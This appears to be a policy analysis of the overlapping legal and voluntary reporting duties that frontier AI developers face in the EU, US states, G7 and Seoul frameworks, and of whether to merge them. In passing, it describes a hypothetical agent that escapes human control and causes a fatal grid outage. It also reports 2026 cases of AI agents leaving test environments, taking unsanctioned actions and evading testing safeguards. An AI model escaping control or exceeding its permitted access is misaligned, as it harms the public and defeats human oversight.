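The possible fines also differ. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine this company up to $60 million (3% of its worldwide yearly sales). California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The tables below call these the "EU fine" and the "state fine".

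### Before release

| Document | Source and status | Reader | Deadline | Public? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model exceeds the EU threshold | EU AI Act (binding) | European Commission | Within two weeks | The Commission lists such models | EU fine |
| Full safety framework | EU code (voluntary way to meet a binding duty) | AI Office | Approved within four weeks of the notice and by 15 February at the latest; sent within five business days | Summary, where needed | EU fine for breaching the act |
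| Published safety framework | California and New York (binding) | The public | Already in place | Yes, with redactions | State fine |
| Published safety framework | Seoul commitments (voluntary) | The public | February 2025 | Yes | None |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | New York and Illinois (binding) | State agencies | Before operating a frontier model there, from 1 January 2027 | List of companies that have filed | $1,000 a day |
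| The model itself, for testing | Agreements with the institutes (voluntary) | British and American institutes | Not public | Mostly no | None published |

The EU notice is due long before the others. The model passes the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations when its training is 5% complete, so the company may have to notify the Commission months before release.

The company can use much of the same safety framework for several instruments. California requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its models. New York lists the same ten but requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California asks how it "approaches" them. It makes sense to write one version that meets New York's standard. That version would also keep the Seoul promise to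 publish a framework, if it covers the thresholds and safeguards in the Seoul text.

For the EU version, the company must also define measurable tiers of risk and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, according to the text of the code reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. That forecast would be useful to competitors. The AI Office receives it without redactions, while the public gets at most a summary.

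Giving a model to an institute does not trigger the state duty to publish a transparency report at release. All three states define deployment as making a model available to others, but exclude access that is mainly for evaluation. The federal early-access scheme is less clear-cut because it gives trusted partners the model before the public launch. On a plain reading, that is deployment, so the company would have to publish its report when the partners get the model, perhaps weeks before the launch. The company could redact details to protect national security, but the state laws do not mention this kind of early access.

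### At release

| Document | Source and status | Reader | Deadline | Public? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, or a system card with the same content | California, New York and Illinois (binding) | The public | 1 March | Yes, with redactions | State fine |
| Model Report | EU code (voluntary way to meet a binding duty) | AI Office | 1 March, or up to 22 March with an interim report | Summary, where needed | EU fine for breaching the act |
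| Report on tests, limitations and effects | G7 code (voluntary) | The public | With each significant release; no set date | Yes | None |
| Information on how the company keeps its promises | Seoul commitments (voluntary) | The public; home government for sensitive details | None | Partly | None |

State laws require the company to publish basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The laws allow this information to go in a system card, so one document can serve all three states. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format. If the card covers matters such as bias and privacy, it can also serve as the G7 report on the release.

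The EU Model Report goes further by requiring the company to describe the model's design and training, include its system prompt (the standing instructions the company gives the model), and explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable. The company must also say what would invalidate that explanation. The AI Office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days, but only if it believes the company is acting in good faith and quickly receives an interim version with the main justification.

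### In the year after release

| Document | Source and status | Reader | Deadline | Public? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | California, New York and Illinois (binding) | An agency in each state | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | No | State fine |
| Updated Model Report | EU code (voluntary way to meet a binding duty) | AI Office | By 1 September 2027, then every six months | Summary, where needed | EU fine for breaching the act |
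| New G7 report | G7 reporting framework (voluntary) | The public, through the OECD | Within 12 months of the last | In full | Possible delisting |
| Review of the safety framework | California and New York (binding) | The public, if the framework changes | Yearly; material changes published within 30 days | Changes and reasons | State fine |
| Assessment of the safety framework | EU code (voluntary way to meet a binding duty) | Company staff; AI Office receives any update | By 1 March 2028 | Summary of an update, where needed | EU fine for breaching the act |
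| Renewed statement of ownership and contacts | Illinois and New York (binding) | State agencies | Yearly in Illinois, every two years in New York | List of companies that have filed | $1,000 a day |
| Independent audit | Illinois (binding) | The public, a state agency and the attorney general | Yearly from 2028; published within 30 days of receipt | Summary and redacted report | State fine |

On the standard schedule, the company writes four internal-use summaries a year and sends each to three states, making 12 submissions. It can probably send all three states the same text. The company needs agreement from New York and Illinois to use a different schedule, but California lets it choose any reasonable one.

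The company can skip the six-monthly EU update in some cases, for example if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month.

From 2028, Illinois will require the company to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the state's rules on frameworks and transparency. Neither the G7 code nor the Seoul commitments provides for such an audit. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents but does not have to decide whether the model is safe. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

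The Seoul commitments and the OECD principles add no filings at this stage.

### One incident and its deadlines

Suppose that at 9:00 on Monday 7 June 2027, the developer learns that an agent running on its model has escaped human control at a European electricity company. The agent has seriously and irreversibly disrupted the operation of the grid, and a patient has died in the resulting power cut. All three states would class this as a "critical safety incident", because the term covers any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death. None of the three definitions requires the death to occur in a particular place.

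| Time limit | Latest time in the example | Recipient | Source and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 8 June, 9:00 | Police or another suitable authority | Three state laws (binding), if people are still in imminent danger |
| 2 days | 9 June | AI Office and any relevant national authority | EU code, critical infrastructure |
| 72 hours | 10 June, 9:00 | New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act (binding) |
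| 72 hours | 10 June, 9:00 | Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | SB 315 (binding) |
| 10 days | 17 June | AI Office and any relevant national authority | EU code, death |
| 15 days | 22 June | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 (binding) |
| 4 weeks after the first EU report | 7 July | AI Office and any relevant national authority | EU code, if the incident is unresolved |
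| 60 days after resolution | 28 September, if resolved on 30 July | AI Office and any relevant national authority | EU code, final report |
| None | None | Other companies and governments | G7 code and Seoul commitments (voluntary) |
| Not public | Unknown | British and American institutes | Testing agreements (voluntary) |

The code sets two further deadlines for a first report: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days for a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A company that has not signed the code must still report serious incidents under the AI Act.

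The time limits may also start at different moments. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. California's time limit starts when the company discovers the incident, which might be later. Under the EU code, the company reports even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. A company with one incident team would sensibly count every time limit from the earliest of these moments.

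If the company includes the death in the two-day report, it won't need a separate first report by 17 June. The two-day report also contains most of what the states require: the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the company's response. For the states, the company has to add why the incident meets their definition and whether it involved internal use. The EU's final report must also include a root cause analysis.

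The differences are larger for other incidents. If a thief copied the model's weights and nobody was hurt, the EU code would require a report within five days. The state laws would require one only if the theft later contributed to a catastrophe, such as an attack that caused more than $1 billion in damage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that the Californian and EU rules differ in the harms they cover and found no duty to report near misses. The EU code requires data on near misses only where they seem connected to a serious incident.

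Common reporting forms could save the company some work. On 4 November 2025 the European Commission published a template for incidents involving models with systemic risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. In draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) also said that the AI Act's incident monitoring aims to align with the OECD's reporting framework "wherever possible". The company could therefore base its internal record on the OECD template but would still have to file separately with each authority.

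### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, according to Schwab and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and reached outside systems. The incidents affected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other organisations. That month, Britain's AI Security Institute also reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across ten test runs.

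OpenAI and Anthropic told the public about the incidents and voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. The office considered the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

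The companies replied, and on 6 December the Commission was still assessing their answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had not announced a fine or a finding that either company broke the law, but formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

The press reports do not link the companies' disclosures to the G7 code or the Seoul commitments. The July accounts fit action 4 of the G7 code, but the companies could have published them for other reasons. It is also unknown whether either company made confidential disclosures to the American institute or other governments.

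California's 15-day rule probably did not apply. No injuries or damage on the scale of a catastrophe have been reported. The rule also covers models that deceive their developers, but only outside tests designed to provoke that behaviour, and only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. If either company did file a report in California, the public might not know, because the state exempts these reports from its public records law. From 2027 the state must publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, but without naming the companies.

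The EU position is more contested. A serious cybersecurity breach would fall under the code's five-day limit, but some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption excludes this kind of testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The code covers a model's whole life, including development before it goes on sale, which favours applying the limit, but a voluntary code cannot extend the act's reach. Timing also complicates the matter, because the companies published their accounts shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, although the act's rules had covered new general-purpose models since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

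The case suggests that a public account and a voluntary set of documents may not satisfy a regulator. The developer in the example should therefore expect further questions and keep the underlying records ready.

### What the company can write once

The most useful shared document is a complete internal record of each test, with the model version, settings and results. The company never publishes this record, but staff can draw on it for every other document.

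| Material | Where the company can reuse it | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | System card, EU Model Report, G7 report, discussions with institutes | Level of detail for each reader |
| Published safety framework | California, New York, Seoul commitments; Illinois from 2028 | Risk tiers, forecasts and other additions for the EU |
| System card | Three states and the G7 code | Machine-readable summaries for Illinois |
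| Internal-use summary | Three states | Little besides the submission itself |
| Account of an incident | EU and three states | Reasons why it qualifies under each law |
| Audit report | Illinois; supporting evidence elsewhere | Any assessment the other body needs |

The EU code reduces some repetition within its own system. A company does not have to repeat a risk assessment that is still appropriate, and its Model Report may refer to information the AI Office already has. The code also gives the institutes' network a small role. If the AI Office endorses the network for this purpose, companies must consider relevant information from it when they identify risks.

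A developer can meet most of the record-keeping requirements by keeping everything for ten years after a model's release. The code requires developers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years after release and incident records for five years. The states require them to keep unredacted versions of published documents for five years, and Illinois requires them to keep the audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. A developer would therefore need to keep incident records longer if the incident happened more than five years after release, and the audit report longer if the model was still in use then.

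Researchers disagree on whether a company will keep its European practices separate from those elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe the argument that a company can release the same model in every market with different paperwork, and so can cheaply reserve full documentation for the EU. Others reply that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that building a different version for each market costs too much. In the example, both arguments are partly right, because the company would test and protect one model for everyone but give the full Model Report only to the AI Office.

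Reusing a document can also change its legal effect. At Seoul, the company promised to halt development in the extreme case. If it copies that promise into the framework it publishes for California, breaking the promise could lead to a fine. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise keeping the promise in a separate document.

A separate G7 report still carries legal risk. The three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban also covers statements outside the documents that the states require, so a false claim about biological-weapons testing in a G7 report could lead to a fine in California, even though the OECD does not verify the claim.

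### Where publication and confidentiality conflict

Suppose the American institute finds a way around the model's safeguards two weeks before release, and the company fixes the flaw. Each reader is entitled to a different amount of information.

The states require the company to summarise its own risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The company may redact details whose publication would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, the kind of information it removed and why. In its G7 report, it can leave out the method of attack and just tick a box to indicate that a national institute took part in testing.

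The EU code is more difficult to satisfy because it allows redactions in a Model Report only if national security law requires them. An ordinary confidentiality clause in a testing agreement does not justify a redaction. If the finding belongs in the report, the company may have to either submit an incomplete report or breach its agreement. It can avoid this by negotiating permission in advance to share findings with regulators.

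A weakness that an institute agreed to keep secret could still become public if outside researchers find it independently. The EU code requires the company to give some independent evaluators free access to its most capable model, unless that model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. The company normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

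Incident reports create fewer conflicts because the authorities treat them as confidential, but the risk of lawsuits remains. The EU code says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and New York's law allows a company to argue that someone else was responsible. Neither rule prevents a victim's lawyers from using the facts in a report if they obtain it.

### What compliance costs

No published study appears to have measured how much time or money a developer spends on all this work. The OECD's estimate of three to four hours covers only the G7 questionnaire. New York and Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of running their laws, but neither law sets an amount. Audit fees in Illinois are also unknown, since the first audits are more than a year away.

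Companies complain about overlapping rules. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman (2026), an executive at the software company Salesforce, says that differing definitions of risk and transparency cause "compliance headaches" and presents the G7 reporting framework as part of the answer. Salesforce has a stake in the matter, because it sells AI agents and helped to develop version 2.0 of the form. The complaint is plausible, given the number of filings in the example, but Goldman doesn't estimate the time or money involved.

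A smaller company would have much less to do. Suppose an independent developer with $80 million in yearly revenue released the same model.

| Duty | Developer with $2 billion | Developer with $80 million |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework under state law | Required | Not required |
| State transparency report | Basic facts and risk summaries | Basic facts |
| Internal-use summaries | Required | Not required |
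| State incident reports | Required; fines possible | Required, but the fines apply only to large developers |
| Registration and fees in New York and Illinois | Required | Not required |
| Illinois audit | Required from 2028 | Not required |
| EU Model Report | Full detail | Less detail if the company qualifies as small or mid-sized |
| G7 report | Voluntary, same form | Voluntary, same form |

The $500 million threshold in the state laws includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large group cannot avoid these duties by releasing the model through a small subsidiary. The EU's compute threshold applies regardless of revenue, so the European rules burden smaller companies more than the state laws do.

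Fixed costs also take up more of a small company's budget. If each company spent a hypothetical $1.5 million on lawyers and compliance staff, that would be less than 0.1% of the larger one's revenue and almost 2% of the smaller one's. The exemptions in state law reduce this problem, but they also mean that the public learns less about an equally capable model.

Governments also need staff to read these filings. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, even though they assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the chapter's requirements.

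## Why have governments kept the instruments apart, and would joining them help?

Developers have to send similar material to several bodies partly because governments gave those bodies different members and jobs. Governments also have reasons to keep them separate, including secrecy and the prestige of running their own process. In 2026 the G7 promised talks on making risk assessments easier to compare, but it did not create a shared procedure for any two of the four instruments. Researchers who study overlapping institutions mostly doubt that a single body would do better, although several of the usual arguments for having many bodies look weak when applied to these four instruments.

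### Different members, different jobs

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI counted how many countries took part in seven non-UN initiatives, including the OECD principles, the Bletchley Declaration and a G7 ministers' statement. Seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. The first figure means little because only G7 members could join the G7 statement. The second figure is a better measure of exclusion, and most of those 118 countries are in the global South.

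A new count that included more recent initiatives would probably find fewer outsiders. About 90 countries and organisations have adopted the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. The Hiroshima Friends Group had 66 members in March, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026), and 70 by August, according to 春夏冬. But adopting the declaration or joining the group commits a government to very little.

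| Arrangement | Participants | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | 47 adherents | Yes | No |
| G7 code | Seven countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU in 2023; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |
| Institutes' network | Nine countries and the EU | Yes | No |

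The two summit declarations are the only instruments that both the United States and China have endorsed, and they are the least demanding for developers. To merge the G7 code into the summits, governments would have to negotiate the code's 11 actions with China or stop inviting China.

The instruments also serve different purposes. The OECD publishes every answer to the G7 questionnaire, while an institute may need to hear about a flaw that would help criminals if it became public. One procedure could not easily handle both public reporting and confidential disclosure.

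Different purposes only partly explain the separation. The institutes in Britain, Canada and Japan have similar jobs and a network in which to meet, but no duty to share results with one another.

### The American turn away from "safety"

G7 leaders issued a statement on AI at their 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. Only eight of its 47 commitments recognised any risks. The G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks the summits, wrote that the leaders had deliberately shifted the emphasis from AI's risks to its rewards, with President Trump "fully on board".

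The vocabulary has changed too. In 2023 the G7 code called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. In the G7 (2026) digital ministers' declaration of 29 May, the phrase became "secure, responsible and trustworthy". Ministers used "secure" throughout the passages on AI, and used "safe" and "safety" only when discussing children online.

The ministers gave no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether the American delegation asked for it. Britain had already renamed its own institute in February 2025, but the wording suits an American government whose representative in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI outright.

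Governments still discuss the dangers. In May the ministers named cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. According to 春夏冬, the chair's statement from their October meeting, which the United States attended, also covered loss of control. The change to "security" therefore matters less for testing than for any attempt to merge the instruments. The word fits the institutes' work on weapons and hacking, but it describes the OECD principles poorly because they also cover fairness, privacy and labour rights.

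### Hosts and secrets

Governments gain influence and attention from hosting these initiatives. Japan launched the Hiroshima process, Britain coordinates the institutes' network, and France used its G7 presidency in 2026 to launch version 2.0 of the reporting framework. 春夏冬 pointed out that Japan benefits when the G7 builds on existing work, because Japan can bring along the framework it already promotes. If a new international body were created, governments would have to compete again over who designs and leads it.

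Governments may want to keep their own processes, but this is an inference, because none has openly opposed a merger for that reason. The rivalry also has some benefits. For example, many more French organisations filed G7 reports in the year France hosted.

Secrecy is probably the greater obstacle. On 20 October, Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the G7's online ministerial meeting for the session on protecting children. The session on frontier AI was only for the G7 and the OECD, even though Kenya and South Korea both belong to the institutes' network. This is weak evidence of distrust, since hosts often invite outsiders for a single topic, but it is consistent with the agreement between Britain and Canada, which plan to use Five Eyes intelligence channels for their most sensitive reports.

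### What governments decided in 2026

Governments made several attempts to bring the instruments closer together during the year, and news coverage often ran their decisions together with their ideas.

| Date | Occasion | What governments decided | What they only proposed or discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May | G7 digital ministers' declaration | To open talks on comparing risk assessments | A common method |
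| 17 June | G7 leaders' summit in Évian | To have officials assess frontier AI's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs | A "trusted partners" scheme |
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | To appeal jointly for mandatory testing | An international oversight body |
| 22 September | Canadian minister's talks with G7 counterparts | Nothing | A "technology stability board" |
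| 13 October | Renewed partnership between Britain and Canada | To share information on risks and testing practice | Staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations |
| 20 October | G7 digital ministers' meeting | No new body | A high-level group |

G7 ministers came closest to joint implementation in the May declaration. They promised discussions that would include members of the institutes' network and the OECD, aimed at "improving mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". They also called the G7 reporting framework a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches more coherent.

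Developers define their risk thresholds differently. An agreed method for comparing them could be useful to readers even without a shared form.

The ministers set no deadline and named nobody to lead the work. They promised to start the talks "under France's G7 presidency", which ends on 31 December 2026. The United States takes over in 2027 and could drop the subject. 春夏冬's account of the October meeting mentions no result from the talks.

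According to the Japanese ministry's provisional translation of the chair's statement, G7 members considered several ways to improve coordination, including a dedicated high-level group that could also act when a serious development in frontier AI unfolds quickly. The group would connect the G7's channels, but it would not automatically connect the G7 code to the summits or the institutes.

Canada's idea is more ambitious. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). He had raised AI safety with other G20 countries a few days earlier. Prime Minister Mark Carney had said the previous week that a body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense.

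The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together central banks, finance ministries and bodies that write financial standards, monitors risks to the financial system, and reviews whether members carry out what they agreed. It has no legal power over them and doesn't examine individual banks. Solomon's board would therefore need staff, secure facilities and access to models that the Financial Stability Board has never needed. The comparison works better for a board that only coordinates the existing institutes. China belongs to the Financial Stability Board, which shows that such a body can include rivals, but Canada has not said whether China would have a seat on the new board.

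The "trusted partners" scheme arose from a more immediate problem, the American ban on foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. G7 leaders discussed a way for other countries or companies to get access, mainly to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). In the American executive order of June, the same phrase means the organisations that receive a model before its wider release. If the G7 scheme goes ahead, a foreign institute might need to qualify as a trusted partner before it can test an American model, which would give Washington a say in who does the testing.

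Governments keep adding new texts. The September appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, responded to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Stanciuc reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it. The Paris Call followed seven weeks later, with a different group of signatories.

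### Regime complexes

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of international institutions that overlap on one subject and have no hierarchy among them. Raustiala and Victor introduced the term in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), a study of the rules on who owns and may use the genes of crops and wild plants. Separate bodies for farming, trade, patents and biodiversity had all made such rules.

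Raustiala and Victor drew several lessons from this case. Older agreements usually shape what negotiators can agree on next. Governments take an issue to the body most likely to give them what they want, a practice called forum shopping. They may also deliberately create rules that are inconsistent with one they dislike, to put pressure on it. When broad rules conflict, governments often resolve the conflict only while putting the rules into practice.

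The AI instruments fit much of this description. The G7 copied many of its code's actions from the White House list, and signatories of the Paris Call promised to build on existing frameworks. But the last lesson applies less well. Governments and companies eventually have to choose between binding rules that conflict, whereas a company can ignore one of two voluntary codes. Inconsistencies among the AI instruments can last for years because nobody has to resolve them.

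Keohane and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), placed regime complexes between a single comprehensive institution and complete fragmentation. They argued that loosely linked bodies can adapt better when governments have different interests and nobody knows which policies will work. They also proposed six tests of whether a regime complex works well: coherence, accountability, determinacy (whether the rules are clear), sustainability, epistemic quality (whether the rules match scientific knowledge) and fairness.

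The AI instruments do worst on accountability and determinacy. No official body checks whether companies keep the Seoul commitments, and each company sets its own risk thresholds. The instruments do better on epistemic quality, because the institutes are improving their testing methods and the International AI Safety Report gives governments a common account of the research.

### The case for joining them

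The argument for integration depends on five premises:

1. Separate instruments make developers and governments repeat work.
2. Companies and governments can choose the instrument that asks least of them.
3. Some risks and countries fall between the instruments.
4. The repeated work burdens small companies and poorer countries most.
5. A joint system would fix these problems without creating worse ones.

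The voluntary instruments cause only a modest part of the duplication. A large developer's deadlines come mostly from EU law and US state laws, and the OECD estimates that the G7 form adds only a few hours' work. If governments merged the G7 code with the Seoul commitments, the developer would still owe the same reports to the EU, California and New York. Repeated tests by AI safety institutes are a larger burden, though some repetition catches errors.

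Companies take part selectively. Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, for example, signed the Seoul commitments but have never filed a G7 report. Governments are selective too. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit declaration in 2025 but endorsed the milder New Delhi text a year later.

A company gains no exemption from one instrument by joining another, so this is not quite forum shopping in the usual sense. Closer integration could create that problem, which barely exists now. If authorities began accepting one another's tests without first agreeing on a minimum standard, a company could start looking for the easiest assessor.

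Governments can also use forum shopping to get past a deadlock. When UN talks failed to agree on a ban on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate elsewhere, and they completed a treaty the following year. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) argues that a central body could discourage forum shopping, but that the practice sometimes helps.

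The gaps between the instruments are more serious. Nobody officially checks whether companies have published the safety frameworks they promised, and nobody compares those frameworks with the companies' G7 reports. A joint secretariat could easily do both, but it could not find out whether a company followed its framework, because none of the instruments would give it the power to inspect. If the G7 and the OECD merged their work without inviting new countries, most of the 118 countries outside the seven initiatives would also remain outside.

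Some of the evidence on small organisations comes from a private discussion in April 2026, which *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarised without naming the speakers. Some participants argued that reconciling overlapping obligations diverts effort from improving safety practices, and that smaller organisations and public bodies suffer most. They were probably thinking of law and technical standards as well as voluntary codes. A small company can ignore all four of these instruments, and state laws exempt it from many of the other obligations.

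The premise is stronger for small countries. Suppose a foreign ministry has two officials who work on AI. In the seven weeks from 21 September 2026, they would have had to follow the Call for Control, Canada's proposal, the G7 chair's statement and the Paris Call, while preparing for the Geneva summit and keeping up with the OECD and the UN scientific panel. A large government can send a different specialist to each, but the smaller one has to skip some meetings where others may make decisions that later affect it.

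The fifth premise matters most, because a merger could make matters worse even if the first four were all true. Tanner and colleagues reported a concern that harmonisation would drift towards the lowest common denominator. The New Delhi Declaration offers some support for that concern, since both the United States and China accepted it but it did not mention safety or risk.

### The case for keeping several

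In 2025, Kerry and colleagues made the best-known argument for plurality. They compared AI governance to the internet, where data can take many routes and one broken connection rarely stops the traffic. They argued that separate bodies can try different ideas at once, and that the rest can continue if one fails. They thought it was too early to consolidate international governance.

The most attractive part of this argument is that some efforts will succeed and others fail, giving governments what Kerry and colleagues call "natural experiments". The AI instruments have already produced one. Companies stopped publishing new safety frameworks after the single Seoul deadline passed, but several early G7 participants also missed their yearly renewal. This suggests that a recurring deadline helps only if somebody enforces it.

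But governments learn from an experiment only if someone compares the results, and none of the four bodies has that job. A good idea can still spread, as it did when California's legislators turned the voluntary safety framework into a legal duty, but that took a legislature with the power to act. The summit hosts made no similar use of what they could have learned from the G7 form.

Resilience seems at first to be a convincing reason for keeping the institutes separate. In June 2026, American officials told their centre to stop publishing reports on models. The other institutes could continue their work, and the network completed its joint guidance the next month. If a single central institute had received the same order, no other institute could have continued the work.

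The weakness is that these institutes depend on the same few American companies. If Washington blocks foreign access to a model, institutes in London, Tokyo and Ottawa may all lose it at once, even if their budgets and staff are independent. The internet comparison fails here because the different routes all lead to the same companies. Tanner and colleagues reported that, in their discussion, Anthropic's Mythos model served as a reminder that voluntary frameworks depend on continued information sharing.

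Small groups seem to produce texts faster. The G7 agreed on its code less than six months after Japan launched the talks, whereas American and European regulators needed 21 years to finish recognising each other's inspections of factories for human medicines. Cihon, Maas and Kemp also warned that a central institution could be slow to create and brittle once it existed. But drafting speed is a poor measure of progress. The G7 needed another 16 months to open its questionnaire, and the ministers who promised at Seoul to work on shared risk thresholds have not produced any.

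Separate bodies also make it easier to include rivals. China can attend a summit, and the Five Eyes can still share sensitive test results only among themselves, without negotiating with China. Cihon, Maas and Kemp describe a trade-off between strict rules and wide participation. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among countries that already share economic and security interests.

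This arrangement has so far produced wide agreement on very little and closer cooperation among a few allies. None of the four instruments has even a rudimentary procedure for verifying that rival developers have paused simultaneously. OpenAI and Anthropic say they would need such a procedure before pausing themselves. Merging the instruments would not create one unless the US and Chinese governments both wanted it.

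Roberts, Hine and colleagues, in *Global AI Governance* (2024), attribute much of the difficulty to competition between states and the poor performance of existing international institutions. A new central body would inherit both problems. They prefer to strengthen the existing regime complex, which they consider weak, by improving coordination and giving its institutions more capacity. The evidence from 2026 supports their view of the politics, since no proposed body was created. It gives less support to the hope that coordination will improve.

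### Four remedies

Governments could join the instruments in very different ways, and most of the disagreement disappears once a proposal specifies which one it means.

| Remedy | Change for a developer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One international body | Submits models or evidence to a new organisation | Could set common rules and check compliance | Governments disagree on its members, powers and access to secrets |
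| One reporting form | Reports on the G7 code and the Seoul commitments together | Cheap, quick and easy to compare | Does not show whether the answers are true |
| Narrow recognition | Some test findings count in a second country | Reduces repeated testing | Helps only participating countries |
| No change | Continues to deal with each body separately | Needs no negotiation | Leaves promises unchecked and small states stretched |

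Supporters of a single body disagree about what kind it should be. Kerry and colleagues noted that Guterres, Altman and two of Altman's co-founders at OpenAI have called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check whether countries have declared their nuclear material honestly. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but confirming that a company had disclosed every copy of a model would be much harder.

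In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they agreed on independent testing and a body led by the United States but differed over Washington's role. An American-led body would be close to the main developers and might get access quickly. Making it acceptable to China would be harder, and allies that had just lost access to American models might also hesitate. The body would regulate the three executives' own companies, so governments should examine carefully how much independence each plan gives it.

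A single body would be worth creating if it had legal authority, secure facilities and enough members to cover the leading developers. Without those, it would mostly repeat what the OECD and the institutes already do. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation, because governments would find it hard to replace.

A single reporting form is much more realistic. The OECD already runs a website, a questionnaire and a yearly calendar for the G7. It could add a section where Seoul signatories link to their safety frameworks, state their thresholds and explain any changes. The Seoul commitments would then have a regular deadline and a public record, which they currently lack. The participants Tanner and colleagues describe already saw the G7 form as an "anchor" that other instruments can build on, but they warned against giving too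 many instruments that status.

A combined form would still be voluntary, so it would not cover Meta, Mistral and xAI unless they chose to file. Governments might also weaken the questions to attract more companies. The OECD could guard against this by keeping a short compulsory section for model developers, including a question on thresholds that they cannot answer with a general description. Confidential findings would have to stay elsewhere, since the OECD publishes the whole report.

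Narrow recognition, in which institutes accept the factual record of one another's tests, could cover some of that confidential material. Britain and Canada are the obvious candidates because, according to the Cabinet Office, they already plan to share technical information and explore coordinated evaluations. Their institutes could begin with one type of cyber test on models that anyone can download, then add unreleased models if developers agreed.

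Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that technical systems can be interoperable, meaning that they exchange and use the same information, while laws need only be compatible. Two institutes can therefore share a format for test logs without their governments agreeing on which risks to tolerate. The main drawback of such sharing is that Kenya or Singapore could be left repeating tests that richer allies had already shared among themselves. A rule letting other institutes join once they met published security standards would reduce this problem.

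Leaving the instruments alone is reasonable for the OECD principles, which do not call for company filings. It is harder to defend for the Seoul commitments, whose only deadline passed in February 2025. It also has a drawback that grows as governments issue more declarations. *Decoding AI Governance*, a report discussed by Tanner and colleagues, sorted policy instruments by how abstract they are and counted 15 layers in 2025, compared with eight in 2020. It also argues that well-connected instruments can remain coherent without becoming the same.

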